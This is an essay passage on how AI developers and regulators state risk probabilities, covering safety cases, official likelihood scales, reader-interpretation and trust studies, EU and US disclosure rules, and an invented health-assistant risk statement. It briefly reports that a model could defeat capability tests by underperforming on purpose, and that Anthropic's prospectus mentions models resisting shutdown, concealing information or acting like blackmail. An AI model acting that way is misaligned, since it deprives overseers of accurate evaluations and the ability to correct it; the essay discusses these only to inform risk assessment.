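In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. These reviews can stop a model. Anthropic's risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, mostly describe models that people are already using. Anthropic also reviews models before its staff can use them widely, but according to Mowshowitz that process is much shorter, consists mainly of discussions among a few people, and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Both companies still decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

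Google DeepMind takes another approach in its safety case on scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge. DeepMind argues that a model could not scheme successfully even if it tried, which is called an inability argument. In July 2026, SaferAI published a review by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also worked on the 2011 paper about conservative claims for reactor software, so some of the same people are bringing methods from older safety-critical industries to AI.

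Anthropic's Claim 1 is also an inability argument. Such arguments have the advantage of depending only on a model's capabilities, not its goals. But they have to be renewed with new tests for each more capable model. A model could also defeat the tests by performing badly on purpose, though only if it were capable of deception. The tests are therefore most trustworthy for models that are clearly incapable and least trustworthy for those that have just become able to deceive.

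A reviewer can judge confidence in a safety case by estimating the probability that each claim is false and adding these probabilities. The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum, whether or not the claims are independent. Suppose a case needs eight claims to be true and the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each. The probabilities of error add up to 40 percent, so confidence that the whole case holds could be as low as 60 percent. If the claims were independent, it would be 66 percent.

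A false claim does not always lead to harm, so the reviewer should also ask how much the risk would rise if each claim failed. In the invented example for Anthropic's argument, a 5 percent chance that Claim 1 was false gave an expected harm of 10.2. Halving that chance would lower the figure to 7.7, while eliminating all context-dependent misalignment would lower it only to 9.9.

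## How readers understand likelihood words, numbers and ranges

When a developer rates a risk "very low" without giving a number, readers have to guess what probability it means. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food safety assessors have tried to solve this by giving each likelihood word a range of probabilities. Psychologists have since tested whether readers interpret the words as the writers intended.

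### Three official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses the likelihood scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted its scale from the IPCC's, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use it.

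| IPCC | ICD 203 | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | no term below 1% | Almost impossible, 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely, 0–5% (optional) | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Extremely unlikely, 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Very unlikely, 5–10% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 10–33% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
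| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 66–90% |
| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Very likely, 90–95% |
| Extremely likely, 95–100% (optional) | Almost certain, 95–99% | Extremely likely, 95–99% |
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | no term above 99% | Almost certain, 99–100% |

The same word can mean different things on different scales. A 15 percent chance is "very unlikely" to a US intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a European food safety assessor. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so an event with a 0.5 percent chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* describes an earlier assessment in which "very unlikely" meant 1 to 10 percent and the bands did not overlap.

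### What the lowest band hides

The IPCC and EFSA each have a single term for everything below 1 percent. Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a death this year and another has a 1 in a million chance. Both are "exceptionally unlikely" to cause a death, although the first is 5,000 times as likely to cause one. We would expect about five of 1,000 systems like the first to cause a death in a year, but only one such case in a thousand years from 1,000 systems like the second. Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, and the same term would have covered them all.

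A likelihood word also means little unless the report states how much use it covers. In the earlier example, a chatbot has a one in ten million chance of causing serious harm per conversation, so harm is exceptionally unlikely in any one conversation. Over a year, at least one serious harm is very unlikely if the chatbot has a million conversations, about as likely as not if it has ten million, and virtually certain if it has a hundred million.

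### Separating likelihood from evidence

All three organizations distinguish how likely an event is from how good the evidence is, but in different ways. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between sources as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence in a finding, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these confidence levels as probabilities. A probability given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings instead of a probability.

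"Very low" describes weak support for a finding in an IPCC report but a small danger in Anthropic's risk grades. A reader who knows one convention could easily misread the other.

US intelligence analysts may state a confidence level as well as a likelihood, but an ODNI directive forbids them to put both in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would break this rule. The rule keeps the two ideas apart, but according to the National Intelligence University, the directive did not define confidence levels, so agencies have used them inconsistently.

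EFSA's assessors include as many sources of uncertainty as they can in the probability itself, rather than using a separate confidence scale. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* explains that they describe in words whatever they could not include. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, they call the assessment inconclusive.

These rules would lead to very different reports on the health assistant. After its clean audit, the chance of at least one serious harm next year was 18, 80 or 96 percent, depending on the prior. An IPCC author would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. An intelligence analyst might write "very likely" and say in a separate sentence that confidence was low. An EFSA assessor could report a range of 18 to 96 percent and list the uncertainties the range does not include. The range is the most useful of the three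 to a hospital deciding whether to use the assistant, because it shows how uncertain the chance of harm still is.

### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors intended. One group read the sentences alone. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each likelihood term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

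Readers' estimates were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC's definitions. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33 percent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of those who saw only the words gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's band. Access to the table raised this share only to 7.5 percent.

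Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, but not enough. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17 percent, so at least half of these readers still gave a figure above the printed limit. Across the four main terms, the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's bands fell from 53 to 41 percent. Readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges of their own, which suggests they paid attention to the numbers.

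The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get enough examples of the low terms, and some of the new versions contained double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger survey that gave similar results, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27 percent of readers understood the terms correctly from the words alone, compared with 40 percent when the numbers appeared beside them. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that including the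 numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

Budescu suggested to Verma and colleagues that some people could not keep their beliefs about the climate out of their answers. If so, a reader who already thinks AI is dangerous might give a higher figure for the same statement than one who does not. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need to change the format, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection. But people who misread a word usually don't know it, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the format.

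Readers tend to interpret likelihood words as closer to 50% than the writer meant, which makes rare harms seem more likely. If a developer described a 1 in 10,000 chance as "very unlikely", many readers could think it meant 1 in 3.

### How the event changes the word

A 2003 experiment by Patt and Schrag, cited by Budescu and colleagues, found that communicators and their audiences interpret likelihood words differently, and that interpretations vary with the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag suspected that this could lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. If a report calls a disaster "very unlikely", the severity might therefore lower readers' estimates, while their tendency to interpret likelihood words as closer to the middle of the scale raises them. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger for an AI system that could kill someone.

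A vague description of an event can also change how people interpret a likelihood word. In the Illinois experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The two events also differed in severity and other ways, so vagueness may not fully explain the result. If a developer calls "serious harm" unlikely without defining the harm, readers have to interpret both the event and the word.

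### Whether ranges reduce trust

Developers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure. Others saw the same figure with either a numerical range or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

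| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were small enough to be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source, but the caveat lowered it by 0.21.

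One of the experiments used figures on migration to Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the numbers less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did. This is some reason to expect a similar pattern for AI, which also divides people. In the experiment on the BBC website, a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent around an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The verbal version added only the word "estimated", so that experiment did not test a full verbal caveat.

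Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The statistic was that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34 percent. Adding the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat clearly reduced trust in the source.

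A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, is closer to the case of AI because half the participants read a forecast. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day for the following week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not reduce trust in the forecast or its source. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

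Readers may accept a range partly because they overlook how wide it is. In another of the 2020 experiments, people who saw an unemployment range four times as wide as the one others saw did not rate the figure as clearly more uncertain. The same response would be a serious problem for AI, where ranges can be very wide. A hospital might read "18 to 96 percent" and trust the estimate as much as a single figure. A report's writers could explain in words what the range means for the decision, for example that the evidence fits both a system that will probably do no harm next year and one that almost certainly will.

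Printing a central estimate beside the range also seems to help. In an experiment with eight formats, a range on its own lowered trust in the figure, but a range with a central estimate did not. Readers did not take the word "estimated" as a sign of uncertainty.

### Writing a very small probability

None of these experiments tested how people read a probability below 1 percent. The lowest term in the IPCC studies was "very unlikely", meaning less than 10 percent, and the percentages in the trust studies were 3.9 and 17. The advice to put numbers beside words is well supported for ordinary probabilities, but applying it to a 1 in 10,000 chance is an extrapolation. In the survey mentioned earlier, the public's median estimate of existential risk depended heavily on the form of the question, which suggests that people find very small probabilities hard to express.

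A report can state a probability as "1 in X" or use a fixed denominator. Readers can easily get "1 in 200" and "1 in 5,000" backwards, because the smaller risk has the larger number. The two risks are easier to compare as 50 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. But a fixed denominator has to be large enough for the smallest risk in the comparison, since 1 in a million would become 0.01 in 10,000.

Hart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for frequencies such as "2 in 10,000", which researchers tend to favour, comes from tasks in which people had to combine several probabilities, such as working out the chance of a disease after a positive test. In a study by Joslyn and Nichols that required no such calculations, people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies. Stating a frequency also requires choosing a group of similar systems to count, which brings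 back the reference class problem.

Hart and colleagues recommend frequencies for how often something happens and percentages for how sure the experts are. In their example, a panel is 90 percent sure that a virus would infect no more than 3 sheep in every 10,000. This format expresses Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency". For the health assistant, an assessor who accepted the uniform prior could write that they were 95 percent sure that at most 1.5 in 100,000 conversations cause serious harm. Readers can question the rate and the certainty separately.

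The same advice works less well for the chance that a harm happens at all. Hart and colleagues advise giving the general public the likelier outcome, so a 5 percent chance of harm becomes 95 percent certainty that it will not happen. For rare harms, this makes large differences hard to see. "99.9 percent certain" and "99.99 percent certain" look almost the same, although the chance of harm is ten times higher in the first case. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people view a 10 percent chance of dying more negatively than a 90 percent chance of surviving, and suggest reporting both. This is better for serious harms because readers still see the small chance of harm.

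Some experimental evidence also supports the earlier advice to state added risk in absolute terms. Hart and colleagues also advise leaving out the relative figure, because experiments suggest that it sways people even when the absolute figure is given too. A writer following this advice would report the forecast that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of a major epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, without adding the phrase "five times as likely".

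### Words or numbers

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. Budescu attributes this to the feeling that words are more natural and that exact numbers suggest precision the writer doesn't have. Words can also hide disagreement, since experts who estimate the probability at 2, 5 and 9 percent can all sign a report that says "very unlikely".

Intelligence analysts have resisted expressing probabilities as numbers for decades. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that in the 1970s the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami (2018) lists reasons Canadian analysts have given for avoiding numbers: they found it hard to calculate a probability when they lacked knowledge, feared that a number would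 mislead readers about its precision, and worried that managers would use the numbers to score their performance.

Numerical ranges address the reasonable worry about precision better than vague words do. Readers cannot tell from a vague word how uncertain the writer is, because each reader fills in a different number. A quarter of the Illinois volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent, in cases where the authors almost certainly meant more. A range shows the imprecision the writer intends and can be as wide as the evidence requires. Using ranges also resolves much of the earlier criticism that risk models are falsely precise.

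Numbers let readers score forecasts, which is a good reason to want them even if forecasters worry about being scored. This reason is weaker for very rare harms, since it could take thousands of forecasts to show that a stated 0.1 percent was too high. But readers can still compare numbers and calculate with them. Suppose a harm can happen by eight independent routes, each "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. If each route has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total is about 8 in 10,000. If each has a 10 percent chance, the total is 57 percent. "Very unlikely" fits each route in both cases, so readers can't tell from the words whether the harm as a whole is likely.

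Budescu recommends putting a numerical range beside every likelihood term, and a narrower range where the evidence allows it. EFSA puts the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because English speakers interpret the pair more consistently in that order.

Budescu also wants to change the bands to match how people use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based such a scale on how Americans use them. When they tested it on Australian and British readers, about 40 percent of interpretations fell within the new bands, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. This would help with most climate findings but not with rare harms. People use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above 10 percent, so matching that usage would make the low bands wider. Everyday language has no agreed word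 for 1 in 10,000, so a writer who means that has to give the number.

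## What disclosure rules require and what a full statement contains

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and laws in California, New York and Illinois cover severe risks from advanced AI models, but none requires a developer to state a probability as a number. The EU Code calls for a probability estimate but allows it to be given in words, and the three state laws do not call for one.

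### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models on the market. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

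A company that signs the Code agrees to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk from its model. These risks always include large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the company should base each estimate on its risk modeling, its tests of the model and its monitoring after release.

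The company can choose the format. The Code's examples are a single grade such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A single grade could describe either a frequent nuisance or a rare disaster, which was Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence. The pair of ratings avoids this problem, but the Code does not define "unlikely", and official scales give it different meanings. Only the percentage and euro ranges give figures that readers could compare between companies.

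One argument for leaving numbers optional is that a company forced to give one might invent it, though allowing a wide range would avoid this. The Code also requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art, so an estimate of "moderate" may become harder to defend as numerical methods improve.

The Code requires more detail on the reasoning behind an estimate. The company must send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report explains the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, compares the risk with and without safeguards, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company must revise the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model or its use changes materially, or if a serious incident or near miss undermines the case. For its most capable models, it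 must usually send an update every six months even if none of these things happens.

When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin for possible errors. The Code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to take into account. The margin is an allowance for argument failure, but the Code does not specify its size, and hardly anyone has measured how often AI safety assessments turn out to be wrong.

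Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This forecast can be checked fairly soon, unlike the probability of a disaster. If a company's models kept reaching higher tiers earlier than it predicted, the AI Office would have reason to doubt the company's other estimates.

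The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company could therefore give the AI Office a numerical probability that outsiders never see.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

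- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The 2026 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition, which specifies severity precisely but gives no probability threshold. "Foreseeable and material" implies some minimum probability, but a developer can't tell from the definition whether a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million is material.

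The definition also sets a baseline for added risk by excluding information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot discount its model's help with a weapon just because a competitor's model gives the same help.

Under all three laws, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for those capabilities and apply safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The "results" could be a probability, a grade or a statement that the model stayed below a threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of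 SB 53 set no particular standards for developers' plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. The final law lists more topics but still lets developers choose how to assess risk.

Illinois also requires risk summaries to be machine-readable. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, neither California nor New York requires this. Software could then collect every company's results, but it couldn't compare one company's grade with another's benchmark score.

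The other addition is a yearly audit by an outside party, starting in 2028. Under the act, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are, so a company could pass without having estimated a probability. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the audits more broadly than the act does, as examining model risks and mitigations. To protect the auditor's independence, the act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the company from making payment depend on the result.

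| | EU Code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of probability | Required, but words are enough | Not required | Not required |
| Public information about the risk | Summary, where necessary | Summary of assessments and results | The same, in machine-readable form |
| Conditions that would undermine the conclusion | Required in the report to the AI Office | Not required | Not required |
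| Outside checks | Outside evaluators, or reasons for not using them | A statement of how far outside evaluators took part | The same, plus a yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The exception protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. The ban may still encourage vague language, because a court can compare a published "1 in 10,000" with an internal assessment of 1 in 100, while a company that published "very low" can argue that the phrase fits either figure.

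Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule does not cover evidence that a developer never put in the document. Missing evidence of this kind was one of the gaps METR found in Anthropic's reports.

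### What Anthropic told investors

When a company sells shares to the public, investors may sue if its prospectus leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong.

Anthropic warns in its 2026 prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The prospectus mentions models that resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways that resemble blackmail. About 80 of the 261 pages in its main body describe risks, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Anthropic also warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms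 From Runaway AI* (2026).

None of these reported warnings includes a probability. The Straits Times mentions a chance of more than 10 percent within a decade, but that estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, not from the prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes the estimate as the odds of human extinction from AI, so it concerns AI as a whole rather than one company's models.

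In August, Anthropic had rated the risk of misalignment from its models "low". The prospectus doesn't contradict this, since a catastrophe can be possible but unlikely, and its warnings also cover models that Anthropic has yet to build. But the word "could" in those warnings is compatible with any probability above zero. If a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one would lower their expected value by 0.1 percent, and a 1 in 10 chance would lower it by 10 percent. An investor can't tell from the warnings which figure is closer to the truth.

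The prospectus is more useful about the quality of the evidence. Anthropic tells investors that its models may be aware of its evaluations, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. It also says that some capabilities may be discovered only after they have caused a serious incident. Investors can at least learn from this that a good test result is weak evidence of safety.

### Severity and probability in software security

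Under coordinated disclosure in software security, a person who finds a flaw first tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details once a fix is ready or an agreed period has passed. Two established scores, one for severity and one for probability, help users decide which flaws to fix first. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains both.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker could use it and what damage could follow. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Suppose one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1 percent chance of exploitation, and another has a severity of 6.5 and a 40 percent chance. A company with time to fix only one may well choose the second, even though it would rank far below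 the first by severity.

Anyone with data on attacks can check the EPSS probabilities, because the system scores a very large number of flaws over a short period. If 10,000 flaws each have a 2 percent score, about 200 should be exploited within 30 days. If exploitations are independent, the number would usually fall between 173 and 227, so a count of 400 would show that the scores were too low. Even scores of 0.1 percent can be tested. Among 100,000 flaws with that score, about 100 should be exploited, and the number would usually fall between about 80 and 120.

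These checks have limits. One group of attackers may exploit many flaws at once, which makes the true range wider, and the counts leave out attacks that nobody notices. An EPSS score estimates the chance of exploitation somewhere in the world, so a particular company's risk may be much lower.

An assessor estimating the probability of a rare harm from one AI system does not have thousands of cases or quick results to check the estimate against. AI developers could still check their forecasts of smaller failures this way. For each known technique for getting around a model's safeguards, a developer could publish the probability that users will succeed with it in the next 30 days. Readers could then compare several hundred such forecasts with what happened and see whether the developer's probabilities were roughly right for common failures.

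### Numerical limits on risk

A stated probability matters more if someone has set a maximum in advance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has used 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest tolerable risk of death to a member of the public from an industrial activity, and treats 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, considers similar limits for AI. A risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a model can add to the chance of a cyberattack above a certain size. Developers more often use capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds.

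Suppose the limit is a 1 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack. If experts estimate that a model able to complete a certain hacking task would add 2 points, that task becomes the capability threshold, and a model that can complete it needs stronger safeguards before release. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

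Later proposals mostly keep this indirect approach. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies set a risk tolerance and translate it into measurable indicators of a model's abilities and safeguards. The EU Code requires companies to define risk tiers by capability and allows them to add risk estimates.

The main objection to a numerical limit is that companies would have an incentive to report a figure just below it. If the limit for the health assistant were a 20 percent chance of a serious harm next year, the company would have reason to choose the prior that gives 18 percent over those that give 80 or 96. A regulator of thousands of products could look for a cluster of figures just under the limit, but this would not work with 5 to 15 companies.

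A company could also pass a 5 percent limit by splitting its assistant into five identical ones with a million conversations each. Under the same prior, each would have a 4.6 percent chance of causing serious harm, but the chance that at least one of them causes serious harm would still be 18 percent.

A strict limit can also penalize developers for admitting that their argument might be wrong. In the earlier example of an AI agent, a small allowance for a faulty argument raised the estimated risk from 1 to 6 in 10,000. Under a limit of 2 in 10,000, the developer would pass only by leaving the allowance out.

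A regulator can reduce these problems by prescribing the method as well as the limit. It could require the 95% upper confidence bound from a clean record to meet the limit. This bound does not depend on a prior, so a company could not gain by choosing a convenient one. To lower the health assistant's bound from 75 harms a year to below 10, the company would need to audit more than 1.5 million conversations without finding a serious harm. It could still gain by hiring auditors who miss harms, so the regulator would also have to test the auditors, for instance by planting harmful conversations in the sample.

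These objections don't show that companies should release systems without any limit. A company that sets no limit still decides how much risk to accept, and nobody outside the company can tell when it has accepted too much. For now, the indirect approach seems better for catastrophic harms, because the estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. A direct limit is more practical for harms that a long enough record could reveal, such as injuries from a widely used assistant.

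### Two statements about the health assistant

The four sets of rules would not require any statement about the health assistant's risk of harming individual patients. Such harms fall far short of 50 casualties in one incident, and the EU Code covers general-purpose models, not the systems that companies build with them. A hospital that is thinking of using the assistant still needs to know the risk. The company could tell it this:

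> An independent audit of 200,000 conversations found no serious harm, so the risk to users is very low.

A full statement could read as follows. The whole example is invented, including the version, the safeguards, the reviewer and the conditions for revision.

| Item | Full statement |
|---|---|
| Harm | A death or lasting injury caused by following the assistant's advice |
| Version | Version 4.2, which cannot order medicines and has a filter that directs users with urgent symptoms to emergency services |
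| Exposure and time span | 5 million conversations during 2027 |
| Total or added risk | Total. We have not estimated what would happen to the same users without the assistant. |
| Chance of at least one serious harm | 38 percent, based on the known harms of four older assistants. Other priors give 18 percent (very few harms from comparable systems), 80 percent (Jeffreys) and 96 percent (uniform). |
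| Upper limit | At the 95% level, the audit does not rule out a rate of 1.5 serious harms per 100,000 conversations, or 75 a year. |
| Evidential confidence | Low. The audit was too short to show which prior is right. |
| How we could be wrong | If auditors notice only half of all harms, the upper limit is 150 a year. If harms come in runs of ten, it is 750. If the makers of the older assistants learned of only one harm in five, our 38 percent should be 91 percent. |
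| Review | The hospital chose a statistician, and we paid the fee. We could not edit or block the review. The statistician confirmed the calculations but thinks 38 percent is too low, because companies do not learn of every harm. |
| Withheld | Users' conversations, to protect their privacy, and the filter's exact rules, to make it harder to evade. The statistician saw both. |
| Revision | After any confirmed serious harm, any change to the model, tools or safeguards, more than 6 million conversations in the year, or a rise in urgent symptoms above 2 percent of conversations. Otherwise on June 30, 2027. |

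The short statement does not define "serious harm", so a reader cannot tell whether it includes delayed diagnoses or only deaths. It also does not specify which version of the assistant it covers. If the company later lets the assistant order medicines, the same statement will seem to cover a system that nobody has audited.

The phrase "the risk to users" specifies no exposure or time span. The rate from the Jeffreys prior is small for a person who asks one question, but over 5 million conversations it means 12 or 13 people killed or permanently injured. The full statement covers a year's use and identifies the figure as the total risk, which includes harm to users who might otherwise have followed equally bad advice from a website.

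The word "so" is the most misleading part of the sentence, because it presents the audit as the reason to believe the risk is low. With the prior based on the four older assistants, the audit lowered the chance of a serious harm only from 37.9 to 37.8 percent. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the older systems' record, which the short version does not mention. The full statement names the prior behind each figure, so the hospital can decide which it finds most believable.

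The upper limit shows how little the audit alone can rule out. The entry on evidential confidence explains its grade, because a hurried reader might take "low" to mean low risk. The statement gives numbers for the possible errors so that the hospital can see which matter most. Here, clustering could raise the upper limit tenfold, so the hospital might ask the company to release each update to a small group of users first.

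"Independent" could mean many things, so the full statement specifies who chose the reviewer, who paid and whether the company could block the result. It also includes a disagreement that the company might have preferred to leave out, and lists what the company withheld. The hospital can't tell from the short version whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence.

The short version also has no conditions for revision, so the company could go on using it after a patient had died. Suppose the assistant causes one serious harm in its next million conversations. The estimated probability of serious harm in the following 5 million would rise from 38 to 43 percent with the prior based on the older assistants, and from 18 to 43 percent with the more optimistic prior. A single harm would remove most of the difference between the two estimates, which the clean audit could not do.

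If the company has room for only one sentence, it could still write, "We estimate a 38 percent chance that version 4.2 will cause at least one death or lasting injury in 5 million conversations in 2027, and other assumptions give 18 to 96 percent." Few companies would volunteer this while a competitor advertises a "very low" risk. A rule requiring every company to report the same items would remove that disadvantage.
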